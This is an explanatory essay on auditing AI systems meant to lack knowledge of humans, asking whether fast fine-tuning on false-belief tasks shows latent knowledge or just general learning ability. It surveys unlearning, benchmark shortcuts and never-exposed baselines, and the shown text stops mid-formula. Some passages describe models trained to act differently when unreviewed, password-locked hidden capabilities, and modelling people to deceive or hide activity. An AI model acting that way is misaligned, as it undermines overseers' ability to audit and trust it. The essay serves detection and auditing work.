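# Fast learning of social tasks: telling latent knowledge of humans from general learning ability

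## Why learning speed is taken as a sign of hidden knowledge

Some AI safety researchers have proposed building AI systems that are highly competent in one domain, such as engineering or mathematics, but have no knowledge of human beings. The builders of such a system need a way to check that the knowledge is really absent. One check is to train the finished model briefly on tasks about people and measure how fast it improves. The reasoning is that a model with some hidden knowledge of people should need less training than a model with none.

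Suppose a model's builders try to keep knowledge of people out of it, and the model then masters a social task within a few hundred training steps. The training may have brought out knowledge the model already had, in which case the builders' attempt failed. Or the model may be a good learner that picked up the task from the examples, as it would have picked up a task about crystals or tax tables.

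### The case for leaving people out

The proposal comes from Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*. By a human model they mean any model of what people value or approve of, or of how people think and behave. Their main worry is that a system with such a model is harder to audit. They imagine reviewers inspecting an advanced system's plans for a new city's transit network before anyone builds it. If the system models human approval well, a plan that looks good may be good or may merely suit the reviewers' judgement, and they have only that judgement to go on. If the system has no such model, the fact that a plan looks good is better evidence that it is good.

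They add that manipulating people, or hiding activity from them, is much easier with an accurate model of their psychology, and that software bugs could do worse damage in a system that contains detailed information about human preferences. They do not consider these arguments decisive, and they concede that even abstract puzzles reveal a little about the people who set them. In practice, a restricted model would therefore probably contain some information about humans, and a useful test has to measure how much.

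A model's wrong answer to a question about people is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions to three open models and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer, yet a simple classifier reading its internal states ranked the right answer above every wrong one. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in larger models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could reproduce 95–98% of a set of Wikipedia facts when given the text that had preceded them, but without step-by-step reasoning they could not reliably recall 25–33% of the facts across differently worded questions.

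Latent knowledge is information that a model stores but does not show in its ordinary answers. Greenblatt and Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, found that when developers deliberately suppress a capability, a few good training examples are often enough to bring it back. Training looks like a better way to find latent knowledge than questioning.

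### From relearning to savings

In *Memory* (1885, English translation 1913), Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his own memory by how quickly he could relearn something. He learned series of meaningless syllables until he could recite them, waited, and then timed himself relearning them. He used the time saved as a measure of what he had retained, and it could reveal a memory too weak for him to recite anything. SuperMemo, a company that sells memorisation software, reports that he saved 58% after 20 minutes, 34% after a day and 21% after 31 days.

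The method carries over to neural networks with little change. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a small set of examples. It proceeds in steps, each of which adjusts the model's parameters slightly, and a plot of the model's performance against the number of steps is its learning curve. To compare curves, a researcher fixes a level of performance, say 90% correct, and counts the steps to threshold, the number of updates the model needs to get there. Savings are then the reduction relative to a learner that never had the material:

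savings = (steps for the learner without it − steps for the tested model) ÷ steps for the learner without it

Artificial networks show the effect. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports that speech-recognition models relearn a lost first language 14% faster than models new to that language learn it.

Ebbinghaus knew how long each series had taken him to learn the first time. The auditor of a restricted model has no such record, because the model either picked up its knowledge of people somewhere in its original training or never had any. The auditor therefore has to divide by another learner's time, and much of the difficulty of the test lies in choosing that learner.

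### A social task in miniature

The task needs to be one that knowledge of people would help with. The usual candidate comes from the study of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and intentions to others and use these to predict what they will do.

Ana leaves her bicycle key in a kitchen drawer and goes for a run. While she is away, her brother hangs the key on a hook by the door. Ana comes home and wants her bicycle. Where will she look for the key?

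Ana will look in the drawer. A system that tracks only where objects are will answer "the hook", because that is where the key is. To get the right answer by reasoning about Ana, the system has to represent her belief separately from the state of the world and expect her to act on it even though it is wrong. This false-belief task suits a test of learning speed because a researcher can write thousands of variants, each with one right answer. Its drawback is that only two answers are plausible, so blind guessing scores 50%.

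### Evidence that latent knowledge speeds learning

The best direct evidence for the premise concerns medical codes. The Human Phenotype Ontology catalogues clinical abnormalities and gives each term its own identifier, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia, a loss of coordination. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to supply the identifiers for 800 of these terms. Each epoch, or pass through the training data, included every term-identifier pair in five phrasings, and training ran for up to 20 epochs.

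Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi looked for latent knowledge before the training began. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. When Llama took the most likely one at each point, it got 22 of the 800 terms right. The researchers then drew 50 answers per term at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, and counted a term as latent if at least one answer was correct. Luck could account for very few of these hits, because 50 guesses per term spread evenly over the catalogue's 18,961 entries would be expected to hit only about two of the 800 terms.

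The model learned the terms with latent knowledge in 2.9 epochs on average, and the terms without it in 11.4. Learning peaked at 21.1% of the latent terms per epoch, in epoch 2, and at 9.7% of the other terms, in epoch 4. Within the latent group, terms for which at least a tenth of the sampled answers had been correct took 1.0 epoch on average, and the rest took 3.4. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi adjusted for how often the terms and identifiers occur in the medical literature, and still found that the model learned latent terms at about 2.7 times the rate of the others (2.6 in their text). The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how much the model had learned by the end (98.4% of latent terms and 69.7% of the rest in one place, 100% and 60% in another), but the latent share is higher in both.

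One explanation, which its proponents call speculative, is that latent knowledge speeds up learning by narrowing the search. Training raises the probability of the right answer, and it has less to do when that probability starts higher. An answer with a probability of 1 in 50 is 5.6 bits from certainty, while one of 18,961 equally likely identifiers is 14.2 bits away.

This is good evidence that latent knowledge is associated with faster learning, though it comes from one model under one set of training conditions. Latent knowledge was also not randomly assigned, and the number of disease annotations a term has in the curated database predicted learning speed nearly as well as latent knowledge did.

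An auditor wants to make the reverse inference, from speed to knowledge, but in the same data early learning was a poor guide to which terms had been latent. The average learning times imply that the model had detectable latent knowledge of only about 7% of the terms, or about 55. Around the fourth epoch, it was learning terms without detectable latent knowledge at a rate of about 70 per epoch, more than the whole latent group. So most of the terms it learned at that point, well ahead of the average, were ones for which the sampling had found nothing, although some of them may have had traces too faint for 50 samples to catch.

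The detection method does not carry over very well to tasks about understanding people. One correct answer in 50 attempts at a seven-digit code is unlikely to be a guess, but a model that knows nothing will be right about 25 times in 50 when it only has to choose between a drawer and a hook. Understanding other people is also more like a skill than a list of facts, and Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi expect their approach to be harder to extend to skills, which a model does not learn at a single moment.

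### The confound

In the study of medical codes, one model learned all the terms together, under the same settings and in the same format, so differences in speed had to come from the terms. A restricted model gives its auditor a single curve and no such guarantee. The number of steps to threshold, *T*, depends on at least four things:

*T* = *f*(*K*, *G*, *D*, *S*)

*K* is what the model already knows about the subject. *G* is its general learning ability, meaning how fast it learns new tasks of any kind, regardless of what it already knows about their subject. *D* is the difficulty of the task, and *S* is the training settings, such as the size of each update and the number of parameters that training may change. The auditor wants to infer *K* from *T*, which is small when the model learns quickly. A small *T* is equally consistent with extensive knowledge of people and ordinary learning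 ability, or no such knowledge and excellent learning ability. An easy task or aggressive training settings would also produce a small *T*.

The problem is familiar from research on unlearning, the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. Researchers often check the removal by fine-tuning the model on a little of the removed material and seeing whether the rest comes back (*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, 2025). Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that this check can mislead. They used a set of fictitious authors that other researchers had invented after the release of Phi-1.5, a small model, so the model could not have had latent knowledge of them. After they fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on up to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of these authors, its accuracy also rose on questions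 about the others. Feng and colleagues attributed the gain to accidental regularities in the questions. An auditor could easily mistake the same gain on a social task for hidden knowledge.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that neither accuracy nor the loss curve cleanly separates a latent capability from an absent one. Performance can be identical before training in the two cases, and it can improve with training in both. Part of the early improvement may come only from the model learning what form an answer should take. They think the cases can be told apart by measuring how much generalisable information the model absorbs as the training set grows. This measure also depends on the training procedure, so comparisons have to hold the procedure fixed.

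In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) show how much the training settings matter. They trained five models to misbehave in a particular way, such as leaving out obvious risks, only when the prompt implied that nobody would review the answer. Each had a matching control that always behaved well. Ten kinds of adversarial prompting failed to separate the models from their controls. When both were fine-tuned on open examples of the misbehaviour, the models that already had it learned it faster, but only if training could change a limited share of the parameters. For most of the behaviours, the gap was widest when that share was 3–10%. When training could change too many parameters, the controls caught up, and with too few, neither model learned anything.

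Knowledge can also make learning slower. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on an artificial grammar, then on sequences that used only half of its rules, until the networks stopped producing the other half. In a single retraining run, a network recovered most of the suppressed rules faster than a new network learned them, but it took longer to recover the simplest ones because the training first had to undo the suppression. Slow learning therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge, at least if it was trained to suppress it.

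An invented example shows how large the misreading can be. Suppose a restricted model reaches 90% on false-belief tasks after 300 steps, while a randomly initialised network with the same architecture needs 3,000. By the formula above, the savings are 90%, but some or all of them may come from something other than knowledge of humans. The random network also has to learn what the words mean, that a question follows the story, that the answer is a place in the story, and that an object stays where someone put it. A model trained on engineering problems may already have learned all of this, and none of it is knowledge of people. It could account for all of the 2,700 steps saved, or for 2,000 of them, and we can't tell which from the two totals. To find out, we would need to know how long an equally able model known to lack knowledge of humans would take. If it also took 300 steps, the savings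 due to knowledge of humans would be zero.

Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind on a model built without human data, although one may exist that is hard to find. The closest models are language models whose developers filtered chosen material out of the training text. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the filter removed 8.42% of the main training documents, which leaves a great deal of writing by and about people. Kane and colleagues published the closest test. It checks for behaviours that a model already has rather than for knowledge of humans, and they did not establish how often it raises a false alarm or misses a hidden behaviour.

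## How a model with no knowledge of humans can learn social tasks quickly

A model that knows nothing about people could still reach 90% on false-belief tasks within a few hundred training steps. The answers may follow from a formal rule that the model can find, or the questions may contain accidental patterns that reveal the answers. The model may also have learned about agents that are not human, or training on material that never mentions people may have made it good at learning sequences of any kind.

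### A rule for keeping track of who was present

The story of Ana's key follows the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists first used with children. A first-order question, such as "Where does Sally believe the ball is?" in *Think Twice* (2023), asks what one character believes. A second-order question asks what one character believes about another's belief. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018) gives the example of where Anne believes Sally believes the milk is.

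A short procedure answers both kinds of question:

1. Keep a list of the characters in the room, and update it whenever someone enters or leaves.
2. Whenever someone puts the object somewhere, write down the place together with the current list.
3. To answer a question, go back through these notes from the latest to the earliest, and stop at the first one whose list includes every character the question names. The place in that note is the answer.

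Suppose Sally, Anne and Tom are in a room together. Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box and leaves, and Tom moves it to a drawer. The procedure produces three notes:

| Note | Place | Characters present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | basket | Sally, Anne, Tom |
| 2 | box | Anne, Tom |
| 3 | drawer | Tom |

Suppose the question is where Sally thinks Anne thinks the ball is. The procedure skips note 3, because neither Sally nor Anne was there, and note 2, because Sally had left. Note 1 lists them both, so the answer is the basket. This is correct, because Sally and Anne watched the ball go into the basket together and Sally has no reason to think anything has changed. Anne actually believes the ball is in the box. The ball is really in the drawer, and the procedure gets this right too, because it uses the latest note when a question names nobody.

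People find these questions harder as the beliefs nest more deeply, but the procedure just has more names to check. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025), Lu, Zhang and colleagues reproduce a story in which different groups of characters visit a playroom three times and keep moving a tangerine. It ends with a fourth-order question, which asks where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is. These four are in the room together only on the first visit, so the correct answer is the blue pantry, the last place anyone put the tangerine before Chloe left.

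The procedure contains no facts about emotions, motives or habits, but it does assume that characters notice everything that happens in front of them and nothing that happens elsewhere. Lu and colleagues gave their models much the same instructions: a character witnesses every movement before leaving the room, and can infer another's state of mind only if the two have shared a room or interacted. Although one could call this a fact about people, it is equally true of copies of a file that update only while they are connected.

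If Sally watches through a window without Anne noticing, the notes also have to record who saw whom. If the characters talk to each other, the answer depends on whom they believe. A model without knowledge of humans wouldn't know how readily real people lie or believe each other, but the test that the tangerine story comes from supplies rules for this. Its original instructions state that every character tends to lie, and that characters tend to trust anyone who left the room later than they did.

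A rule this short can be found from few examples. Suppose an ideal learner is choosing among a million candidate rules, and each wrong rule gives the wrong answer to about half of all two-answer questions. Each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong rules, so after 20 examples roughly one wrong rule is left (2²⁰ is about a million). Training a neural network by small adjustments is far less efficient. But a model trained on software logs, for example, may already be able to track which process last read which version of a file. It would then have most of the rule before it saw its first story about people.

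### Patterns in the test questions

Many published tests are easier than this, because a model can do well on them without tracking anyone's beliefs. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters, on three sets of theory-of-mind questions. HiToM contains stories built from templates, like the one about the tangerine. FANToM contains conversations that characters join and leave, and ExploreToM contains stories that a program selected because they were hard for language models. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer, and a program gave it one point for a correct answer and a tenth of a point for the right format.

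Training on 900 examples from FANToM raised the model's accuracy on new FANToM questions from 20.5% to 91.5%. Training on 900 from HiToM raised its accuracy on HiToM from 40.6% to 82.9%. An auditor who saw either learning curve might well conclude that the training had brought out an understanding of people that the model already had.

The untrained model's score of 20.5% on FANToM is far worse than guessing, though, since the main task offers only two answers. The model must have made the same mistake repeatedly or given answers that the marking program could not read. Training that corrected this one fault could account for much of the gain.

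HiToM gives a clearer sign that the model had found some other way to the answers. Sarangi and Salam trained on first-, second- and third-order questions and held back the fourth-order ones. These are the accuracies before training (when the model was asked to reason step by step) and after it:

| Order of question | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 65.8% | 73.3% |
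| Second | 48.3% | 77.5% |
| Third | 29.2% | 86.7% |
| Fourth (not in the training set) | 34.2% | 94.2% |

After training, the model did best on the questions that should have been hardest. A model that used the three-step procedure without error would do equally well on every order, so the procedure does not explain why accuracy was so much lower on first-order questions. Sarangi and Salam's explanation is that the model had learned features of the templates that predict the answer better in higher-order questions. When they trained it on fourth-order questions alone, its accuracy on first-order questions fell from 65.8% to 35.0%.

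Very little of the improvement carried over to other tests. Sarangi and Salam trained seven versions of the model on different combinations of the three sets and tested them on a fourth, OpenToM. They scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, while the untrained model, reasoning step by step, scored 59.2%. The model that had scored 91.5% on FANToM also did poorly on a new type of question about the same kind of conversation. When it had to list every character who knew some fact, it scored 40.9%, compared with 43.0% for the untrained model.

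Lu and colleagues had reached a more mixed conclusion a few months earlier. They trained five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, for 800 steps of reinforcement learning on 3,200 questions from HiToM-style stories and ExploreToM. The smallest model's score on fourth-order questions rose from 23.83% to 85.83%, although it had trained only on questions up to the third order. Its written reasoning was empty. In one published example, it copied the placeholder "reasoning process here" from its instructions and then gave the right answer. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88.4% shorter while its HiToM score nearly doubled.

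The largest models did seem to learn something more substantial. Lu and colleagues took reasoning written by one of them, removed the conclusion, and gave the rest to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy on the fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 77.33%. But a model could score high without explicit reasoning. When Lu and colleagues trained the smallest model on bare answers, 800 examples were enough to bring it to 80.33% on the same questions.

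One group found that the new skill hardly transferred, and the other that it transferred rather well. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the questions explained the difference. They asked a language model to suggest crude rules for answering the questions, turned each rule into a few lines of code, and measured how often it was right. If a rule beat guessing (or always giving the most common answer) by at least 20 percentage points, they marked the dataset as prone to shortcuts. They also checked whether superficial features, such as the length of an answer, revealed which answer was correct. Four of the eight datasets failed these checks, including all three that Sarangi and Salam had trained on.

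The rules are very simple. On HiToM, a model can answer 99% of third- and fourth-order questions correctly by giving the object's location when the outermost character in the question leaves the scene. In one type of FANToM question, the wrong answer always contains the phrase "does not provide". Many ExploreToM questions ask which room something is in when the story mentions only one room. For most of the others, naming the last container mentioned works 72% of the time, and the two rules together reach 87% accuracy.

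This largely reconciles the two results. OpenToM passed the audit, so shortcuts the model had learned on the other three sets did not help there. Lu and colleagues trained and tested on sets that had failed it. Their fourth-order questions came from the same generator as most of the training questions, and the same rule answers nearly all of them. Their models also improved on ToMi without training on it, but ToMi failed the audit too. Zhong and colleagues reproduced the narrow kind of learning when they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ExploreToM. Its accuracy there rose from 62.0% to about 95%, while its accuracy on HiToM fell from 43.6% to about 35%.

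They then trained the same model on OpenToM, which lacked the shortcuts they had looked for, and the gains transferred more widely. After reinforcement learning with written reasoning, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 70.4% on ToMATO, a set of conversations that had also passed the audit, and from 62.0% to 71.0% on ExploreToM. A model trained only on first-order OpenToM questions improved from 45.67% to 74.33% on second-order ones. However, the gain on ToMATO is small, and the larger gain on ExploreToM is harder to interpret because ExploreToM has its own shortcuts. Training on the same OpenToM questions with bare answers lowered the ToMATO score to 56.8%.

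All of these language models had been trained on enormous amounts of human writing before the experiments began, and Zhong and colleagues think that the later training drew on knowledge from that stage. The experiments therefore show that models can learn to pass the tests with little training, but not that a model with no knowledge of humans can. The harder HiToM questions are a partial exception. A rule written in code scores 99% on them, so passing that part of the test clearly requires no knowledge of humans, but we don't yet know how quickly a network without such knowledge would discover the rule.

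### Agents that are not people

A restricted model that has never read about people may still have learned how agents behave. Its training data might describe robots that share a warehouse, programs that bid against each other, or characters in a simulated game. Like people, these agents act on limited and sometimes outdated information.

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) showed in *Machine Theory of Mind* how much a network can learn from such agents alone. They built simulated worlds of 11 by 11 squares, with walls, four coloured objects and a marked square called the subgoal. Each agent was a small neural network that preferred one of the objects and had to visit the subgoal first. In the main experiment, it could see only the 5-by-5 area around itself. An observer network saw the whole grid and had to predict what an agent would do next, after seeing the same agent in four earlier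 episodes.

Rabinowitz and colleagues made false beliefs possible by sometimes shuffling the four objects when an agent reached the subgoal. An agent that could not see the shuffle carried on as if nothing had changed. They then staged a version of the Sally-Anne test. An agent passed its favourite object, walked on to the subgoal, and was about to turn back when the objects changed places. Agents that could see the change mostly did not turn back, while the others turned back as usual.

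The observer predicted both reactions, even though it could see where the object had gone. Its predictions were slightly imprecise about the limits of the agents' vision, and overestimated how much distant changes would affect them. Rabinowitz and colleagues were most surprised that an observer that had never seen objects change places during training made much the same predictions. They concluded that this kind of understanding can arise just from watching competent agents that see only part of their world, and did not attribute it to the network's design, which was simple.

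Unlike the Qwen models, this observer had no human data. The experiment shows that a network can learn about false beliefs without learning about humans. It is reasonable to guess that this would help the network learn a social task in words faster, but Rabinowitz and colleagues did not test that. Their observer had no language, and they did not later train it on stories about people.

An auditor would also have to decide whether such knowledge counts. Kumar and Garrabrant were worried about models of how people think and behave, and a model of grid-world agents is not one. If the audit is meant to find out whether writing about people got through a filter, fast learning that comes from watching robots is a false alarm. It is less clearly a false alarm if the audit is meant to find out whether the system could deceive someone, because a system that can work out what an agent has failed to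 notice has part of what it needs to hide things from a person. The auditor should decide this before the test, since the choice determines what the never-exposed baseline, the comparison model trained without the knowledge in question, may be trained on.

### Learning to learn from symbols

A model can get a head start even from material that contains no agents. In *PRECOCIAL*, Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026) trained very small language models on strings of abstract symbols before training them on any text. Python programs generated the strings according to rules such as matching brackets, sorting or reversing a sequence, doing arithmetic, and tracking a changing state. A filter rejected any program that produced English words. The models also processed text one byte at a time, because the usual way of dividing text into larger pieces is derived from human writing.

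Gu and colleagues had a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rewrite the generating programs over ten rounds. They kept a new version only if it helped a small model learn the target material. They then trained a fresh network on the best program's output for 60,000 steps and fine-tuned it on ordinary data: children's stories, encyclopedia articles or one of two collections of computer code.

The results are in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, the networks that started with symbols reached 2.810 on the stories, compared with 2.932 for networks that started from nothing. On the encyclopedia, the figures were 5.284 and 5.595. Starting with symbols gave no benefit on one of the code collections and a large benefit on the other.

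The difference in speed is more relevant here. When Gu and colleagues pooled all four kinds of data, the pretrained networks took 2,000 steps to reach a perplexity that randomly initialised networks reached in about 3,500. By the savings formula, that is (3,500 − 2,000) ÷ 3,500, or 43%. An auditor who used a randomly initialised network as the baseline would record those savings for a model that had seen only symbols.

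The savings shrink if training continues. The other networks took about 12,000 steps to achieve what the pretrained networks achieved in 10,000, a savings of 17%. The threshold an auditor chooses therefore affects how much of the result comes from general learning ability, and an early threshold is the worse choice. In a comparison on the encyclopedia text, the largest models had the biggest head start, and had it earliest. At 0.15 million parameters the lead peaked at 1.44 points of perplexity after 5,000 steps, and at 3.36 million it peaked at 3.56 points after 1,000. The larger models' lead also disappeared sooner, so after 10,000 steps they had less of a lead than the smaller ones. A brief test would measure the head start near its peak.

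Knowledge of people may have got in through Claude, which has read a great deal about them and saw short samples of the target text while rewriting the programs. Strings of brackets and digits seem unlikely to carry much of that knowledge, and a separate experiment by Gu and colleagues also gives some evidence against this explanation. They used programs that Claude had tuned for block-stacking puzzles and for Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes. Networks pretrained on these programs reached 2.797 and 2.782 on the children's stories, about as good as the 2.795 for programs tuned on the stories. However, there were only three runs of each, and for the block-stacking program the variation between runs was as large as the improvement over no pretraining.

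Gu and colleagues think that what transfers is skill with general structures, such as nesting, operations on sequences and keeping track of a state. If so, the same pretraining might help with false-belief tasks in particular, since the three-step procedure mostly involves keeping track of a state.

Their evidence is limited because predicting the next byte of a children's story is not a social task, and at this level most of the improvement probably comes from spelling and grammar. The models are also thousands of times smaller than the ones in the theory-of-mind experiments. But the general effect does occur in larger models. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model with a billion parameters needed 33% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads) to reach a given level if it was first trained on formal languages. The benefit also depends on which synthetic data is used.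 After 10,000 steps, networks pretrained on data from a published set of generators were slightly worse at predicting the encyclopedia text than networks with no pretraining.

### Which social tasks need facts about people

All four routes work best on tasks whose answers follow from the story itself. These are structural tasks: the events in the story, together with a rule about who can know what, are enough to settle the answer. In a factual task the answer also depends on something about people that the story leaves out. The same short story can give rise to both:

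| Question | What settles the answer | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana's brother moved her key while she was out. Where will she look for it? | Who was present when the key moved | Structural |
| Where does her brother expect her to look? | Who was present when the key moved | Structural |
| Ana is late for work and the drawer is empty. How does she feel? | Being late for work makes people anxious or annoyed | Factual |
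| Ana comes in from her run and goes straight to the kitchen tap. Why? | Running makes people thirsty | Factual |
| Ana's brother has wrapped a large box and won't let her touch it until Saturday. What is on Saturday? | People wrap presents and give them on birthdays | Factual |

Zhong and colleagues make a similar distinction between questions that need only tracking and questions about intentions, emotions or attitudes, and they found the second group much less prone to shortcuts. In one of their examples, a person opens a fridge. In a home this suggests hunger, but in a hospital the person may be fetching medicine. A system that only tracks objects and people could not tell the difference.

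Results on OpenToM offer some support for the idea that tasks requiring background facts are harder to learn without them. After training on answers alone, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 49% to 99% on the simplest location questions, but only from 36% to 65% on questions about a character's attitude. ToMATO showed no similar gap, and the model finished between 87% and 90% on questions about beliefs, knowledge, desires, intentions and emotions. These models had already been trained on text about people, so the results don't show how well a model with no knowledge of humans would do.

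Zhong and colleagues' distinction also doesn't quite match the one an auditor needs. In one of the attitude questions, Matthew loves bananas and wants them within easy reach. Someone then moves the banana away, and the model has to judge whether Matthew's attitude is positive, neutral or negative. A model could get this right by knowing that agents want their preferences met, and the observer network in Rabinowitz and colleagues' grid world learned about preferences of that sort by watching simulated agents. Because the story supplies the only fact specific to Matthew, the rest is close to a structural task.

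A better test would use facts about humans that no general theory of goal-directed agents would predict. Good candidates include facts about embarrassment and about customs for gifts, greetings and mourning, which differ between societies. Bodily needs are a riskier choice for a model trained on engineering, because a workplace safety handbook may well state how much water a person needs when working in the heat.

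## Baseline models that never saw the knowledge being tested

Even with good questions, a restricted model's learning time means little unless the auditor knows how long a model with no knowledge of people would take. The most direct way to find out is to train a second model, with the same architecture and amount of computation, on data that contains nothing about people. The auditor then fine-tunes both models with the same examples, update size and share of trainable parameters. The number of steps the never-exposed baseline takes to reach the threshold is the reference in the savings formula.

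This design holds task difficulty and training settings fixed. Matching the architecture and computation should also make general learning ability roughly equal, so that only knowledge of people can explain a gap in learning speed. The assumption of equal learning ability is the weak point, because a model gets much of that ability from its training data, which the auditor has changed. If the baseline learns too slowly, the savings will be too large and the auditor will find knowledge that isn't there. If the baseline has picked up some knowledge of people, it will learn too quickly, and the auditor may miss the same knowledge in the restricted model.

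A randomly initialised network is the wrong baseline. It takes little compute and certainly contains no knowledge of people, but it contains no other knowledge either. Gu and colleagues found that models trained only on strings of symbols had a clear head start over such a network. They were more careful when comparing the programs that generated the strings. Their search procedure had pretrained networks for between 15,000 and 55,000 steps, so they took the best program from each method and trained a fresh network on it for exactly 60,000 steps. An auditor's baseline likewise needs the same amount of pretraining as the model being tested.

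### Korean and multiplication

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* to find out whether a model that behaves as if it had never learned something has really lost that knowledge. They tested two kinds of knowledge that are easy to separate from the rest of a model's training.

In the language experiment, the reference model had 100 million parameters and learned from 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean. A second model, called the oracle, learned from the English half alone. In the arithmetic experiment, the reference model had 300 million parameters and learned from English text mixed with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division questions. The oracle's training data had extra English text in place of the multiplication and division questions.

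Lee and colleagues then trained the reference model to imitate the oracle, a technique called distillation. The imitating model, or student, adjusts its parameters until the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token match its teacher's. Because they used Korean text as well as English for this, the student learned to be as bad at Korean as the oracle was. The difference between the two models' predictions fell almost to zero. They also put a randomly initialised network through the same imitation training, which gave them three models with nearly the same behaviour and different histories:

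| Model | History | Speed at learning Korean, or multiplication and division |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | Never taught the material | Slow |
| Student that began as the reference model | Taught the material, then trained to imitate the oracle | Much faster |
| Student that began as a random network | Trained only to imitate the oracle | Close to the oracle's |

To measure learning speed, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned all three models on the missing material for 500 steps and tested them every five steps. They repeated this with ten learning rates, which set the size of each update. The student that had once known the material was ahead at every learning rate, in both experiments.

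This is strong evidence that a never-exposed baseline can reveal latent knowledge. The students' learning curves showed which one had once known Korean, although their answers did not. The student that began as a random network also shows that imitation training alone doesn't make a model quick to relearn. It had been through a full course of distillation and had processed Korean text as well as English, yet it learned Korean no faster than an oracle that had seen only English. So extra general training doesn't seem to explain the gap, although the student that began as the reference model had more training than either of the others.

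The Korean oracle saw only 1 billion tokens, half as many as the reference model, so the two were not perfectly matched. The arithmetic experiment avoided this problem by training both models for 1,000 steps on about 100 million tokens, with addition and subtraction making up about an eighth of each mixture. Replacing the removed material is the better practice, but the replacement must also be free of the knowledge being tested. Lee and colleagues used English text from educational web pages, which probably includes some multiplication.

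According to an author's comment in an online discussion of the work, the arithmetic oracle, which had never been taught multiplication or division, reached about 50% on them within 500 steps of the strongest fine-tuning. The reference model, which had learned all four operations in its original training, scored about 87%. An auditor who saw only the oracle's curve might easily have concluded that the fine-tuning had uncovered latent knowledge.

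The oracle's general learning ability may have let it memorise many of the products without working out how multiplication works. The questions used numbers from 1 to 20, so there were only 400 pairs to learn. The oracle had also already learned to read equations and solve word problems about marbles. A restricted model could learn a social task just as quickly if the test stories reuse a small set of characters, places and events.

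Korean text and multiplication questions are also much easier to exclude from training data than knowledge of people. Lee and colleagues built their training data from separate collections, so they could leave one out. Nobody has a collection of all the text that shows how people behave, and filtering every such passage out of ordinary English writing would leave very little.

### Talkie and its modern twin

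Filtering training text by date is easier than filtering it by subject. A model trained only on text from before a certain year should contain no knowledge of later discoveries, as long as the documents are dated correctly. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. The team also trained a second model, with the same architecture and amount of computation, on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages. They offer this second model for controlled comparisons on their Hugging Face page, talkie-lm.

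Digital computers did not exist in 1930, so programming is a natural subject for a comparison. Levine and colleagues tested pairs of old-text and web-text models of various sizes, without fine-tuning them, on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. Each prompt contained a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and a problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct.

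The models trained on old text did far worse than their twins, though they improved slowly with scale. Every correct solution was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples. In the most impressive case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. Talkie changed a plus sign to a minus sign to produce the decoding function.

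Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. It may, but a model that copied the example and occasionally varied a character could also find the answer in 100 attempts. In either case, a model with no knowledge of computers scored above zero on a programming test after seeing a handful of examples. A restricted model that gets a few social questions right after a few examples could likewise have no latent knowledge of humans.

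The Hugging Face developer ricdomolm later fine-tuned both models to work as programmers. *talkie-1930-coder*, trained on 100,000 records of an AI agent working through software-engineering tasks, solved 4.48% of 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. *talkie-web-coder*, made from the twin with the same recipe, solved 5.75%.

| Starting model | Tasks solved in each run, out of 446 | Average |
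| --- | --- | --- |
| Talkie (text from before 1931) | 23, 18, 20, 23, 16 | 4.48% |
| Twin (web text) | 31, 23, 23 | 5.75% |

The model trained on text from before the computer age scored remarkably close to the one trained on the web. Both scores come from models that had trained for about 2,000 steps, and the developer published no scores from earlier in the training, so we can compare where the two models finished but can tell almost nothing about how fast they learned.

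A simple calculation shows how much an end point can hide. Suppose two models approach the same maximum score *c*, and that after *t* steps each has reached

*p*(*t*) = *c* × (1 − *e*^(−*t*/*τ*))

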